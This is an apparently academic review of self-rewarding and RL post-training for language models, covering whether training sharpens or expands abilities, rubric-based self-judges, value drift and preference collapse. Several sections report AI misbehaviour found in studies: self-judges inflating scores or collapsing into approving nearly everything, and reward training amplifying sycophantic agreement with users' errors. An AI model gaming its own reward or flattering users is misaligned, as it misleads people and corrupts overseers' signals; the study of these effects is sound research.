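Much of this dispute concerns reinforcement learning (RL) with a reliable outside check, such as an answer key or a program's tests. The dispute matters for self-training because if RL can only sharpen a model even with an answer key, the model loses little by training on its own judgments instead.

The best-known sceptical evidence comes from Yue and colleagues (2025). According to Tu and colleagues' summary, the gap between an RL-trained model and its base model often shrinks when both get the same number of attempts. Tu and colleagues add that many published comparisons instead give the trained model many attempts and the base model one or five.

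According to Talwar and colleagues, Shao and colleagues (2025) claimed to improve mathematical reasoning with rewards that had little or even negative correlation with correctness. The coin-flip rewards in the RENT experiments also helped, but less. A reward unrelated to correctness carries no information about which answers are right, so such gains must come from the model itself or from side effects of the training procedure. An improvement after RL therefore doesn't by itself show that the model learned anything from the reward.

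But gains from an uninformative reward don't show that an informative reward teaches nothing. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues note that Qwen2.5-Math-7B improves under many training signals, so they repeated their experiments on other model families. In Mittal and colleagues' runs, a reward for correctness did better than a reward for likelihood under the same procedure.

Verma (2026) states the sceptical conclusion in a chapter title of *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, "RL Sharpens. It Does Not Expand". The book draws on runs with one or a few graphics processors, which limits the size of the models and the length of training. Verma also warns about small tests, citing an evaluation whose ranking changed when it grew from 36 samples to 500. On 30 problems, a model with a true success rate of 50% will often score anywhere from about 32% to 68%. A test that small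 could miss a substantial change in pass@k, so an unchanged score can't support a general rule about RL.

RL may also leave pass@k flat because, as *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* points out, standard RL maximises the average chance of success in one attempt. Raising the success rate on one problem from 1% to 2% adds as much to that average as raising it on another from 50% to 51%. The first change raises pass@16 on its problem from 15% to 28%, while the second hardly affects it.

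The alternative that the paper proposes is to maximise the logarithm of the success probability, which expands as

log p = −[(1 − p) + (1 − p)²/2 + (1 − p)³/3 + …]

If p is the chance that one attempt succeeds, then log p = −Σ (1 − p)^k / k, summed over k ≥ 1, where (1 − p)^k is the chance that k attempts all fail. Maximising log p therefore improves pass@k for every k at once, with a weight of 1/k, while standard RL keeps only the first term. In practice, this means averaging the update over the successful responses instead of all responses, so if one response in 16 is correct, it counts 16 times as much as in standard RL.

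*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* reports up to a 20-fold advantage over GRPO in how efficiently extra attempts at test time improve results on mathematics. Both methods use the same answer key, so a flat pass@k after GRPO can't by itself show the limit of what outside rewards can do. However, neither method gets a signal from a problem on which every sampled response fails, so progress on those problems has to come from generalisation.

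Tu and colleagues also list results that seem to go beyond sharpening. Liu and colleagues (2025) trained for much longer than usual, with a KL penalty and periodic resets, and reported solutions that they couldn't obtain by sampling the base model. Andre He, Fried and Welleck (2025) found that GRPO tends to reinforce responses that are already likely. They added a reward for unlikely correct responses, and their model then proved more theorems over many attempts.

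*KARL* (2026), a paper from the software company Databricks, makes the most detailed case for new ability. The researchers trained GLM 4.5 Air as an agent that searches large document collections in many steps, choosing a query, reading the results and deciding what to do next. They graded the agent's final answers and used the grades as the reward.

One test compares max@k, the best score among k attempts, before and after training. On biomedical questions that call for a written report, one attempt by the agent after three rounds of training scored as well as the best of eight by the original, and the better of two beat the best of sixteen. The trained agent improved at every k, whereas greater consistency alone would have raised the score at k = 1 but done little at k = 16.

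For a second task, finding one item that meets several conditions, the Databricks researchers sorted training questions by how often the original model solved them in sixteen attempts. They trained it only on the questions it sometimes solved. Afterwards, 37.2% of the questions it had failed all sixteen times became solvable at least some of the time, and the model became less reliable on 6.4% of those it had always solved. The researchers call this "direct evidence" that RL expands the model's capabilities.

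The 37.2% figure is weaker evidence than it looks. If the original model had a 2.9% chance of success per attempt on each of those failed questions, it would solve about 37% of them at least once in a second set of sixteen attempts. A fair comparison needs that second set, or preferably several hundred attempts per question. The max@k result avoids this problem because it doesn't select questions on which the original model happened to fail.

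On 87 questions where every version of the agent found all the necessary documents, the average number of searches fell from 91 to 32 over two rounds of training, while accuracy rose from 53% to 71%. The original agent made most of its searches after it had already found those documents. It therefore failed some questions because it didn't stop and answer, which training could correct without teaching it anything new about the subject.

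The agent also had to summarise its own history whenever it grew too long. In *KARL*, Databricks researchers tested this skill separately by having one model search and another write the summaries. The original model scored 0.44 when it did both. Using the trained model only for the summaries raised the score to 0.54, while using it only for the searching raised it to 0.46. The trained model scored 0.57 when it did both.

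Most of the improvement on that task therefore came from better summaries, and it carried over to a searcher that had received no training. Selecting the most likely final answer couldn't have produced this. The original model might still have written equally good summaries on rare occasions, in which case training on graded outcomes taught it to write them more often. That would be tilting by an outside reward. Rewarding the model's own likelihood would have favoured those summaries only if they were also the more likely ones.

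## What changes when the model judges by a written standard instead of its own confidence?

A likelihood reward can only favour what the model already tends to write, but a written verdict doesn't have this limit. The same weights produce the response and the score, but the score is based on the finished response and a rubric, so a response doesn't score well just because it is likely. For example, a model may usually answer a question in one line but give higher scores to answers that show their working, because the rubric awards a point for completeness. Training on those scores can make worked answers the more common kind, as in the earlier three-answer example.

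### Do verdicts follow likelihood?

*Why Self-Rewarding Works* treats likelihood as a stand-in for the model's own assessment of quality, but changes in response length suggest that the two can conflict. Responses became shorter when Mittal and colleagues rewarded likelihood, but the average response more than doubled in length over two rounds when Yuan and colleagues rewarded rubric scores. At an average probability of 0.9 per token, 300 extra tokens make a response more than 10^13 times less likely, so rewarding rubric scores almost certainly moved the model toward responses to which it assigned lower likelihood.

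In *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2025) reran the loop on Mistral-7B for three rounds. For each pair of responses, they compared the judge's verdict with the reward implied by DPO, the log-ratio described earlier, which is higher for the response that training has favoured more.

Under likelihood sharpening, the two rankings would always agree, because the likelier response gains more from each round and also scores higher afterwards. In the experiment, they disagreed on 49.5% of newly generated pairs in the first round, 50.3% in the second and 52.5% in the third. Unrelated rankings would disagree on about half. On pairs the model had just trained on, the two rankings disagreed 48% to 50% of the time.

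Zhou and colleagues suggest that the judge may have improved and now rejects its predecessor's labels, or may never have become reliable. Chance-level disagreement fits the second explanation better, at least for a model of this size. The test also used the log-ratio rather than the raw likelihood, so it doesn't directly show whether the verdicts follow what the base model tends to say.

Their remedy is to train the two signals to agree and use only the pairs on which they do. They report a 14% improvement in win rate on a chat benchmark that corrects for length. But both signals come from the same model, so they can agree on a mistake.

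### What the founding experiments gained

Yuan and colleagues measured chat quality with AlpacaEval 2, in which GPT-4 compares a model's answers to 805 prompts with those of GPT-4 Turbo. They measured judging ability by how often the model ranked two responses in the same order as human annotators. The table starts with the model trained only on human-written examples.

| | Before self-training | After one round | After two rounds |
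|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 win rate | 9.9% | 15.4% | 20.4% |
| Agreement with human rankings | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
| Average response length | 1,092 | 1,552 | 2,552 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 60.3% | 59.3% | 57.7% |
| Natural Questions (factual questions) | 35.5% | 33.1% | 31.9% |

In the conference version of the paper, Yuan and colleagues added a third round, which raised the win rate to 23.0%. The win rate rose by 5.4, 5.1 and 2.5 points over the three rounds, and they expect further rounds to add little.

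For 50 prompts, the researchers also compared answers from each of the three models in the table with answers from a baseline trained on the human-written responses but not the judging examples. They did not know which model had written each answer. The later models won by larger margins, as they had when GPT-4 judged, but the researchers acknowledge that longer answers may explain part of the improvement. The win rate barely changed on mathematics and logic prompts, and scores on separate tests of arithmetic and factual recall fell slightly. Yuan and colleagues conclude that the method mainly helps a model use knowledge it already has. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) also says that such methods do poorly in mathematics, but it cites Yuan and colleagues for this, so it adds no independent evidence.

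*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) tried to improve the judge as well as the responses. The researchers started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a smaller Meta model that was already instruction-tuned, and gave it a third role as a "meta-judge" that compares its own judgments:

1. Write seven responses to each prompt and score each one 11 times.
2. Pick the response whose scores vary most, since the judge is least certain there.
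3. Have the model compare the judgments of that response in pairs, in both orders, and rank them from the results.
4. Train with DPO to prefer the best-ranked judgment to the worst-ranked one, alongside the usual pairs of responses.

They also changed how the loop picks response pairs, to stop responses from getting longer. The winner is the shortest response among those with scores near the top, and the loser is the longest among those near the bottom. If scores run from 3 to 5 and the cutoff setting is 0.4, any response above 4.2 can win and any below 3.8 can lose.

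| | AlpacaEval 2, corrected for length | Arena-Hard | Average characters on AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 22.9% | 20.6% | 1,899 |
| After training on judging examples | 25.5% | 24.2% | 1,943 |
| Four rounds, responses only | 35.5% | 27.3% | 2,005 |
| Four rounds, with meta-judging | 39.4% | 29.1% | 2,003 |

The third row is in effect a replication of Yuan and colleagues' loop on another model, with answer length held nearly constant. The AlpacaEval gain remains, so longer answers can't explain all of it. Meta-judging added about four points on AlpacaEval. On Arena-Hard, a set of more difficult prompts also graded by a GPT-4 model, it added less than two, and the error margins of about two points on each score overlap. Of the 8.5-point total gain on Arena-Hard, 3.6 points came from training on judging examples before the loop began.

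The graders in these tests are also language models, and they compare chat answers for helpfulness, which is close to what the rubric measures. A higher win rate may partly mean that the model has moved toward preferences that the judge and the grader share.

The judging improved less clearly than the responses did. On 170 pairs, where chance agreement is 50%, the judge in the responses-only loop agreed with GPT-4's labels 51.5% of the time before the first round and 53.0% after the fourth, with scores between 52.7% and 56.5% in the rounds between. With meta-judging, agreement reached 57.4%. Agreement with human rankings also rose in the early rounds and then declined.

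A judge this weak can still be useful because the loop averages 11 scores per response and trains on responses from opposite ends of the range, so the judge doesn't need to order every pair. After four rounds, GPT-4 agreed with the model's own choice of the best and worst of seven responses 64.5% of the time. In the first round, replacing the model's verdicts with those of Starling-RM-34B, a much larger reward model, lowered the win rate from 27.9% to 24.6%. The Meta-Rewarding researchers suspect this happened because Starling tends to score long answers higher.

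### How much of the standard came from outside

Yuan and colleagues' results allow a rough comparison of how much the rubric and training each affected the model's judging. Before any training on judging examples, the model agreed with human rankings on 65.1% of pairs when it used their rubric, which adds a point for each of five qualities. With an earlier rubric, which had it choose one of five described grades, it agreed on only 26.6%. A figure so far below 50% probably means that tied scores counted as misses. Training on human-ranked judging examples raised agreement under Yuan and colleagues' rubric to 78.7%, and two rounds of self-training then added three percentage points.

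The wording of the rubric therefore affected the judge's accuracy most, the human rankings second, and the loop least. A likelihood reward would have been the same under either rubric.

In *Soft-SVeRL*, Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026) varied the judge and the written standard separately. They worked at the AI company Cohere and used its 7-billion-parameter model, Command R7B. Their task was IFEval, a set of 541 prompts containing instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit or a forbidden word. For each training prompt, a language model wrote a checklist of yes-or-no questions. A judge answered these questions about each response, and the reward depended on how many answers were yes. The program's checks measured the result but weren't part of the reward.

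Command R7B scored 73.9% on IFEval before training. These are its scores after 200 steps of reinforcement learning with fixed judges, GPT-OSS-20B and the larger GPT-OSS-120B:

| Source of the checklist | GPT-OSS-20B as judge | GPT-OSS-120B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Command R7B itself | 75.1% | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model | 82.4% | 84.0% |
| The actual constraints in the training data | 85.9% | 86.6% |

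Dash and colleagues also used a fixed copy of Command R7B as the judge, with DeepSeek-R1's checklists. After the same training, the model scored 73.8%, which was no measurable improvement. The same checklists gave a gain of 8.5 points with the 20B judge. Command R7B apparently couldn't reliably detect the mistakes it made when following instructions. This is evidence against assuming that judging is easier than writing. The test has definite right answers, so a shared taste in prose can't raise the score.

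The format of the standard also matters. When GPT-OSS-20B gave one verdict on a whole response, it approved 48% of the responses that met every rule and 34% of those that didn't. When it judged checklist items one at a time, it approved 87% of the satisfied items and 28% of the unsatisfied ones. Training with the checklist gave 84.2% on IFEval after 500 steps, against 80.8% with whole-response verdicts. The difference disappeared with the 120B judge. Averaging item verdicts reduces random errors, but it doesn't correct a judge that consistently approves the same kind of failure.

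Each of these experiments took a good deal from outside the model:

| Loop | Examples that trained the model or its judge | Prompts | Standard | Other outside choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues | 3,200 human-written responses and 1,630 judging examples | Llama 2-Chat 70B wrote them from human samples | Five-point rubric | Claude 2 compared checkpoints to decide when to stop |
| *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* | An instruction-tuned starting model and judging examples from the same source | 20,000 from Llama 2-Chat 70B | The same rubric, plus instructions for comparing judgments | Length rule; no judge training after round two |
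| Zhou and colleagues | 5,000 examples from the Alpaca dataset, a second instruction set and 2,000 judging examples | 4,000 per round from Alpaca | Two judging prompts | A penalty on length |
| Dash and colleagues, self-judging version | Checklist verdicts with known correct labels | 56,339 from a public dataset | Checklists from DeepSeek-R1 | Learning rate chosen by comparing results |

Some of these inputs can be removed. Yuan and colleagues found that the model in training could write the new prompts itself, and that a model with no judging examples could still judge, though less accurately. The rubric is harder to remove, because without it the model would judge by its own unstated standard for a good answer. None of the four loops comes close to having a model learn from itself alone, so their results can't show what such a model would do.

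### A judge that approves everything

In the Meta-Rewarding experiment, the judge became more generous as training went on. In the second round, when the meta-judge compared two judgments with different scores, it preferred the higher score 97.7% of the time, up from 63.0% in the first round. Its preference for whichever judgment came first also grew. Training on these comparisons raised the average score the judge gave from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5. The researchers measured this on a fixed set of responses from the original model, so the increase came from more generous scoring rather than better responses.

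Adding half a point to every score would leave the DPO pairs unchanged. Score inflation becomes a problem when good and mediocre responses both get the top score of 5, because the scores no longer separate them. The judge partly avoided this by giving scores such as 4.75 and 4.9, although the rubric called for whole numbers. The researchers stopped training the judge after two rounds and trained only the model's responses in the last two rounds.

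Dash and colleagues saw a worse outcome when Command R7B was both writer and judge during continuous reinforcement learning. Its IFEval score fell from 73.9% to 55.1% over 400 steps. They call the failure always-yes collapse, in which the judge answers yes to nearly every checklist item whether or not the response satisfies it. They give two causes.

One problem is that the writer and the judge start with the same biases, so the judge may be most overconfident about the responses the writer is most likely to produce. A judge can pass a test on other people's text and still be unreliable on the text it scores during training.

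Using the same weights to write and to judge raises another concern. With a separate judge, training can raise the reward only by changing the responses. With shared weights, the reward also rises if the judge becomes more lenient, so a higher reward could reflect either this or better writing. But a standard reinforcement-learning update treats each score as a fixed number and adjusts only the probability of the response, so it doesn't directly push the judge toward yes. The judge could become more lenient only through changes to the weights that the two roles share.

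The judge approving every response also can't be what lowers accuracy, because GRPO learns nothing when all the scores in a group are equal. Accuracy probably falls earlier, while the judge approves some bad responses and rejects others.

To stabilise the training, Dash and colleagues made three changes:

- **Repeated votes.** The judge answers each checklist question several times, and an item passes only if at least 75% of the answers are yes. With three votes, all three must agree, and with eight, six must.
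- **Training the judge.** The model also learns from checklist verdicts with known labels, and from its own recent responses where the votes were lopsided enough to serve as labels.
- **A penalty on yes votes.** If a response fails any checklist item, training lowers the chance of a yes on every item in that response that received at least one yes vote.

After 100 steps, the version with three votes and a weak penalty scored 75.6%. Adding the model's own recent responses to the judge's training raised the score to 76.3%, and using eight votes raised it to 77.0%. A stronger penalty did worse, probably because it also suppressed deserved approvals.

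The best result is about three points above the starting score, on a test where chance alone can move a score by about two. The stabilised runs were a quarter as long as the run that collapsed, so they don't show that the remedy would keep working in a longer run. The remedy also depends on correctly labelled verdicts, which self-judging was supposed to make unnecessary. The run with the fixed 20B judge had gained 8.5 points after 200 steps without any of these measures.

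### When a judge prefers its own kind of text

One way a judge can favour its own output is by giving a bonus to anything the same model wrote. This would change nothing in Yuan and colleagues' loop, because every candidate comes from that model and the bonus cancels within each pair. It would matter if the judge compared its own responses with responses from another source, or if scores had to clear a fixed threshold, as they must in Dash and colleagues' checklists.

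The judge might instead prefer, among its own responses, the ones it finds most familiar. This brings likelihood back into the verdict. Suppose the judge's score is the rubric score plus w times the response's log-probability. In the earlier three-answer example, the base probabilities were 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the rubric gave 2 points to the third answer and none to the others. With beta at 1, one round of training gives:

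| Weight on familiarity (w) | First answer | Third answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.22 | 0.65 |
| 1 | 0.39 | 0.47 |
| 2 | 0.59 | 0.28 |
| 3 | 0.76 | 0.14 |

If the penalty is measured from the current model, then over many rounds the model converges on the response with the highest sum of rubric score and w times base log-probability, whether the judge stays frozen or updates. The third answer's log-probability is 0.92 lower than the first's, so its 2-point lead in rubric score eventually wins only if w is below about 2.2. An answer that starts at one in a million has a log-probability about 13 lower than the first's. On a rubric from 0 to 5, it can't win once w exceeds 0.38, however badly the likelier answer scores.

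The narrow sharpening claim can therefore be partly true of a judge with a written rubric, to a degree that depends on w. Researchers could estimate w by comparing a judge's scores with the base model's log-probabilities for the same responses, while holding quality fixed by some outside measure. Dash and colleagues argue that a judge may be overconfident about familiar responses, but they don't measure this effect. The self-refinement experiments in *Pride and Prejudice* showed models overrating their own revisions, but didn't separate familiarity from other errors. Responses grew longer in Yuan and colleagues' loop, which suggests that total likelihood had little weight there, since it falls with length. The judge could still have preferred text that is likely per token, such as stock phrases, because that preference doesn't penalise length.

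### Better scores and narrower answers

Self-training can also raise a model's accuracy while narrowing its output. Wu, Li and Liu (2024), in *Progress or Regress?*, call this self-improvement reversal. They trained LLaMA-2-7B, Mistral-7B and LLaMA-3-8B for several rounds on the models' own answers to questions in common sense, mathematics and programming. Mistral's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 61.8% to 72.8% with the best of three training methods. Gains usually levelled off after four or five rounds.

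In the Mistral runs, the first model missed some problems that a later model solved. When given up to 64 attempts at those problems, the first model found the answer nearly every time. This means little for the common-sense questions, because they are multiple-choice and can be guessed. For mathematics and programming, it is better evidence that training mainly made the model more reliable.

The answers became less varied over the rounds by all three of Wu and colleagues' measures: the range of word sequences, the similarity in meaning between answers, and the share of distinct equations. Variety fell among both correct and wrong answers.

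To test generalisation, Wu and colleagues trained the model on GSM8K and tested it on algebra problems at five levels of difficulty. Two methods that involved imitating the model's own correct answers lowered accuracy. Training only with DPO after the first round raised it, but widened the gap between the easiest and hardest levels. They conclude that the model improved on simple problems at the expense of hard ones. Their measure doesn't establish this, because it divides the gap by the accuracy on the easiest level. If accuracy rose from 40% to 50% on the easiest problems and from 10% to 11% on the hardest, the measure would worsen from 0.75 to 0.78 even though the model improved on both.

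These experiments are often relevant to self-training, but they don't test self-judging. Wu and colleagues first trained each model on the known solutions, then selected its answers by checking them against those solutions. The selection was therefore always right about the final answer, yet variety still fell. A loss of variety in a self-judging loop may likewise come from repeatedly training on a selection of the model's own output, so the loss alone doesn't show that the model's verdicts caused it.

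## Are values sharpened in the same way as answers?

Suppose a model takes one side of a moral dispute 60% of the time and the other side 40% of the time, and always words each side the same way. Raising both probabilities to the eighth power and rescaling gives about 96% and 4%. If self-training sharpened values this way, it would turn a mild lean into near-certainty.

However, a model can usually state a view in many ways, and likelihood sharpening acts on strings of text. Suppose six wordings of the majority view have a probability of 10% each, while two wordings of the minority view have 25% and 15%. Squaring these probabilities gives the majority wordings a total of 0.06 and the minority wordings 0.085, so the minority view now has about 59% of the probability. The table shows the majority view's share in both cases.

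| Exponent | One wording per view | Six wordings against two |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 2 | 69% | 41% |
| 4 | 84% | 12% |
| 8 | 96% | 0.4% |

The minority view wins in the last column because its probability is spread over fewer strings. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, describe a related problem in reward models fitted to human comparisons. The same answer can be paraphrased in many ways, and the number of paraphrases in the data often reflects how researchers sampled and filtered the responses as much as what people prefer.

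A judge that scores the position and ignores the wording avoids this problem. It gives all six majority wordings the same score, so tilting doesn't change their relative proportions and multiplies the odds between the two views by exp(score difference / beta). With beta at 1, a one-point preference for the minority view raises it from 40% to 64%, however many wordings each view has. EMPO, which groups answers by meaning and rewards the larger groups, would strengthen the majority view in both of the cases above. The effect on a lean therefore depends on whether the reward attaches to wordings or to positions and, if a judge sets the reward, on which position the judge favours.

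### Values as directions inside the model

In *Why Does RLAIF Work At All?*, Young (2026) proposes an explanation of where a judge's preferences come from. RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, is training on a model's verdicts, which are typically guided by a constitution. Young's latent value hypothesis is that a model learns human values from its original training text and represents them internally, but makes little use of them when it writes. In this account, a constitution brings those values out in the model's verdicts, and training on the verdicts carries them into its writing.

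The theory is a linear model. When a network processes a prompt and a response, it computes long lists of numbers, and Young treats one such list as a point in space. A response's score along any direction in that space is how far its point lies in that direction. Young assumes three directions matter. Scores along the value direction give a response's true safety, apart from some noise. Scores along the writing direction give the base model's log-probability, up to a constant for each prompt. A constitution determines the judging direction, and the judge tends to prefer whichever response scores higher along it.

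With those assumptions, the formula for the optimum becomes an addition:

new writing direction = old writing direction + judging direction ÷ beta

If the judging direction equals the writing direction, the sum is the old direction multiplied by 1 + 1/beta, which is exactly likelihood sharpening. The narrow sharpening claim is therefore a special case of Young's model, and it doesn't apply to training with a constitution because the judging direction then differs from the writing direction.

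Young works through a two-dimensional example in which the first coordinate is safety and the second is everything else. The writing direction is (0.1, 0.995), so safety has little effect on what the base model writes. A good constitution gives a judging direction of (0.95, 0.31), and a harmful one gives (−0.8, 0.6). The last column of the table shows the probability that the model picks the safer of two responses that differ only by one unit of safety, with beta at 1.

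| Judging direction | New writing direction | Safer response |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | (0.10, 0.995) | 52% |
| Same as the writing direction | (0.20, 1.99) | 55% |
| Good constitution | (1.05, 1.305) | 74% |
| Harmful constitution | (−0.70, 1.595) | 33% |

Young also states that, when the change is small, average safety rises if and only if the judge's scores and true safety have a positive covariance among the base model's responses. This is Tomihari and Sato's condition with safety in place of accuracy and the judge's score in place of log-probability. The problem of coverage also recurs, because the covariance is zero on any prompt where all the base model's responses are equally unsafe.

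Under the theorem, any positive covariance is enough for training to help, although Young's abstract suggests that training helps when the constitution tracks true values better than the writing direction does. That comparison affects only the size of the gain. Likelihood sharpening also passes the test in the table, where it moves the safer response from 52% to 55%.

Young argues that the constitution should track values better because it is directly about values, while most training text has nothing to do with them, so values have little influence on the writing direction. This is plausible, but the formal version of the argument assumes that the constitution's direction nearly matches the value direction, which is most of what it needs to explain.

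Young is only partly right that no outside information enters the process. In the example, the same weights end up at 74% under one constitution and 33% under the other. The model supplied the meaning of both constitutions, but the person who chose between them decided which way its values moved.

### Limits on what a constitution can bring out

A judge can't act on distinctions that the model doesn't represent, which limits how much the process can gain. Young uses a number, rho, to measure how well the model represents safety. The square of rho is the share of the variation in true safety that the representation captures. A perfect judge choosing between two random responses gains about 0.56 standard deviations of safety over picking at random, and a judge with the best possible constitution gains rho times as much. If the representation captures 64% of the variation, rho is 0.8 and the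 judge misses a fifth of the available gain. Young proves this only for a choice between two responses with normally distributed noise, and says standard arguments extend it to whole models.

Young also proves that harmful constitutions exist if the training text contains antisocial norms and some prompt can bring them out. The proof relies mostly on the second condition, which Young calls a mild assumption. Such a constitution could look harmless. Young suggests that principles about being "authentic" or "not being preachy" might select directions opposed to safety without anyone noticing, and recommends testing constitutions by their effects on behaviour.

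The theory fails for values that have an ideal level, such as assertiveness. A judge that always prefers the more assertive response improves a timid model but makes a pushy one worse. If training continues, the timid model also becomes too assertive. Young acknowledges this limitation and gives formality and level of detail as other examples.

Young ran no experiments and relies on three earlier findings. Arditi and colleagues (2024) found a single direction that controls refusal in 13 chat models. Erasing it stopped the models from refusing, and adding it made them refuse harmless requests. The direction existed before safety training. Pan and colleagues (2025) found that safety training shifted the early layers of Llama 3 8B mostly along one direction. Lee and colleagues (2024) found that the quality of the trained model fell by 4% when they replaced a large judge with a smaller one, and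 by another 11% when they used an even smaller one.

The refusal result is the strongest of the three, since it shows that something close to a value can exist as a direction before any training on preferences. But refusing is a behaviour, and a model could refuse without representing why a request is harmful. The effect of judge size fits the theory, but it fits equally well with the simpler idea that larger models follow judging instructions better. Dash and colleagues saw a similar effect of judge strength on word limits and forbidden words, where values play no part. Nobody in these three studies measured which direction a constitution activates, or checked whether training adds that direction to the model's writing. Young's single-author theory fits the evidence, but its distinctive predictions are untested.

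Young also does not settle what happens over several rounds. The model's writing moves steadily in one direction if the model keeps getting that direction from the constitution, but the direction can drift if training changes how the model reads the constitution.

### When a 60% preference becomes a near-total one

The formula for the optimum can exaggerate a preference even when the reward records it accurately. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, traced this to the KL penalty and called the extreme case preference collapse. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback.) Suppose 60% of annotators prefer response A to response B. Under the Bradley-Terry model, A's reward is then higher by ln(0.6 ÷ 0.4), or 0.41. These are the trained model's probabilities for A:

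| Base model's probability for A | beta = 1 | beta = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 98% |
| 90% | 93% | 99.8% |

Only the top-left entry matches the annotators' preferences. A small beta exaggerates those preferences, and a base model that already favours A adds its own preference to theirs. Xiao and colleagues proposed a different regularisation term, designed to make the model's probabilities match people's preferences.

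When a model judges its own responses, its preferences can be exaggerated before training starts. Suppose the model prefers response A on 60% of its readings. If researchers take the majority of eleven readings, A wins about 75% of the time. Repeating the judgment reduces noise when one response really is better, but on a contested question it also hides how divided the judge was. Halpern and colleagues say that many developers similarly reduce human annotators' split votes to a single winner.

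A model can also lose variety when the reward doesn't favour any answer over another. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Preference Optimization*, asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to invent people with a first name, a birthplace and a job. The reward checked only the format of the output, so it favoured no particular name. Before DPO training, the model already called more than 10% of its characters Astrid. Training reduced variety further, and the loss was larger when the model generated new training responses as it went than when they were all sampled beforehand, because the model was then learning from its own increasingly narrow output. A moral view that the judge neither rewards nor penalises could presumably disappear in the same way.

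### Sycophancy as a test of what grows

Sycophancy, the tendency to endorse a user's mistaken belief, is a value-like trait that researchers can measure against facts. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive exactly when training on a reward increases it. For each prompt, they divide the base model's responses into those that agree with the user's error and those that correct it. The change in the share that agrees is

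p × (1 − p) × (agreement weight − correction weight) ÷ Z

where p is the base model's share of agreeing responses, each weight is the average of exp(reward / beta) within that group, and Z is the usual normalising constant. Suppose every agreeing response scores one point higher than every correcting one, with beta at 1. A model that agreed 30% of the time then agrees 54% of the time, while one that agreed 1% of the time reaches only 2.7%. The same bias in the reward does much more damage where the model was already undecided.

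When the change is small, this reduces to comparing the two groups' average rewards. With stronger training, rare high scores start to matter. Suppose every correction scores 1, while 99% of agreeing responses score 0 and the other 1% score 8. Agreeing responses average only 0.08, so gentle training makes them rarer. At a beta of 1, though, the few that score 8 raise the agreeing group's weight to about 31, against 2.7 for corrections, so agreement becomes more common. An experimenter who tested only gentle training would therefore predict the wrong direction for stronger training.

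Shapira and colleagues also trace the reward back to the people who compared responses. The gap in average reward between agreeing and correcting responses depends only on comparisons between the two, through the average log-odds that the agreeing response wins. If agreement wins 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten and 1% of the time in the tenth, it wins 54% of comparisons overall. But its average log-odds are slightly negative, so a reward model that fits those comparisons exactly gives corrections the higher average score.

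They tested this on factual questions to which they had added a user's mistaken belief or a challenge such as "Are you sure?". For each prompt, they generated 64 responses with an instruction to agree and 64 with an instruction to correct the error, then scored them with publicly available reward models. Agreement had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. They then sampled responses without those instructions and kept the one with the highest reward. As the number of samples grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where agreement had scored higher and fell on those where correction had.

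The second test is good evidence for the mechanism because the researchers had measured the reward's bias beforehand, on responses from a different model. The 30% to 40% figure is a less certain guide to practice because it comes from responses written on instruction. Without such instructions, a model might produce agreement and correction of quite different quality.

None of these rewards came from the model in training. Shapira and colleagues suggest that feedback based on explicit rules or on a model's oversight could avoid annotators' biases, but that would depend on the judge. The formula applies to any reward, including a model's judgments of its own responses, and a model that learned from human preferences may have learned the same preference for agreement. But a judge that knows the right answer might reward corrections. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that bias is worst when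 the person who wrote the prompt also labels the responses, because that person rewards whatever matches their own mistake. A model that judges itself could likewise favour errors that it shares with the user.

### Can preference training change a value?

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tracked models' stances through each stage of post-training. They started from four Llama and Qwen base models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They adapted 550 questions on 11 contested topics from PRISM, a set of prompts written by people in 75 countries. They sampled five answers to each question and had GPT-4o classify each answer as supporting, neutral or opposing. Its labels matched the researchers' own on 92 of 100 checked answers.

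Most of the movement came early, when the models learned to follow instructions by imitating example responses. Training on WildChat, a set of real conversations with chatbots, raised the 3-billion-parameter Llama model's probability of giving a neutral answer on immigration by 0.38, nearly all of it within the first tenth of training. Training on Alpaca, a set of synthetic task instructions, instead raised the probability of a supportive answer by 0.15. Neither dataset was created to teach opinions, but these shifts matched their contents, since 72% of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral and 67% of the Alpaca ones were supportive.

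Preference training on two standard datasets then changed stances much less. Bhatia and colleagues describe the drift as minimal, but their figures are more mixed. On climate change, the SimPO method raised support by 0.27 and PPO raised it by 0.20, both larger shifts than Alpaca produced on immigration. On abortion, no method moved any stance by more than 0.13.

The researchers suspected that the preferred and rejected responses in standard datasets rarely differ in values, and found that most pairs differed mainly in style. To get pairs that did differ in values, they had a larger model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, write two responses to each of 9,453 prompts, one supporting a position and one opposing it. In one set of runs they marked all the supporting responses as preferred, and in the other, all the opposing ones.

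The results on immigration for the 3-billion-parameter Llama model depended on the training method. PPO, which uses a separate reward model and a KL penalty, hardly moved the model in either direction. When the preferred responses matched the model's lean toward support, DPO produced a drift of 0.53 toward support and SimPO 0.15. When they opposed that lean, DPO moved the model only partway toward opposition, which did not become its main stance.

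Bhatia and colleagues attribute this asymmetry to the way DPO measures each response against the starting model. The tilting formula gives a simpler explanation. Adding 2 to the log-odds of a stance raises its probability from 45% to 86%, or from 5% to 28%. The same increase therefore looks like strong reinforcement of a stance the model already held and weak adoption of one it rarely took.

The runs also show that real training can end far from the formula's optimum. A smaller beta should let the model move further, as it did with PPO, but with DPO a larger beta produced more drift. The DPO loss multiplies the log-ratios by beta, so a larger beta gives larger updates at the start, which would explain the result if training stopped long before the optimum.

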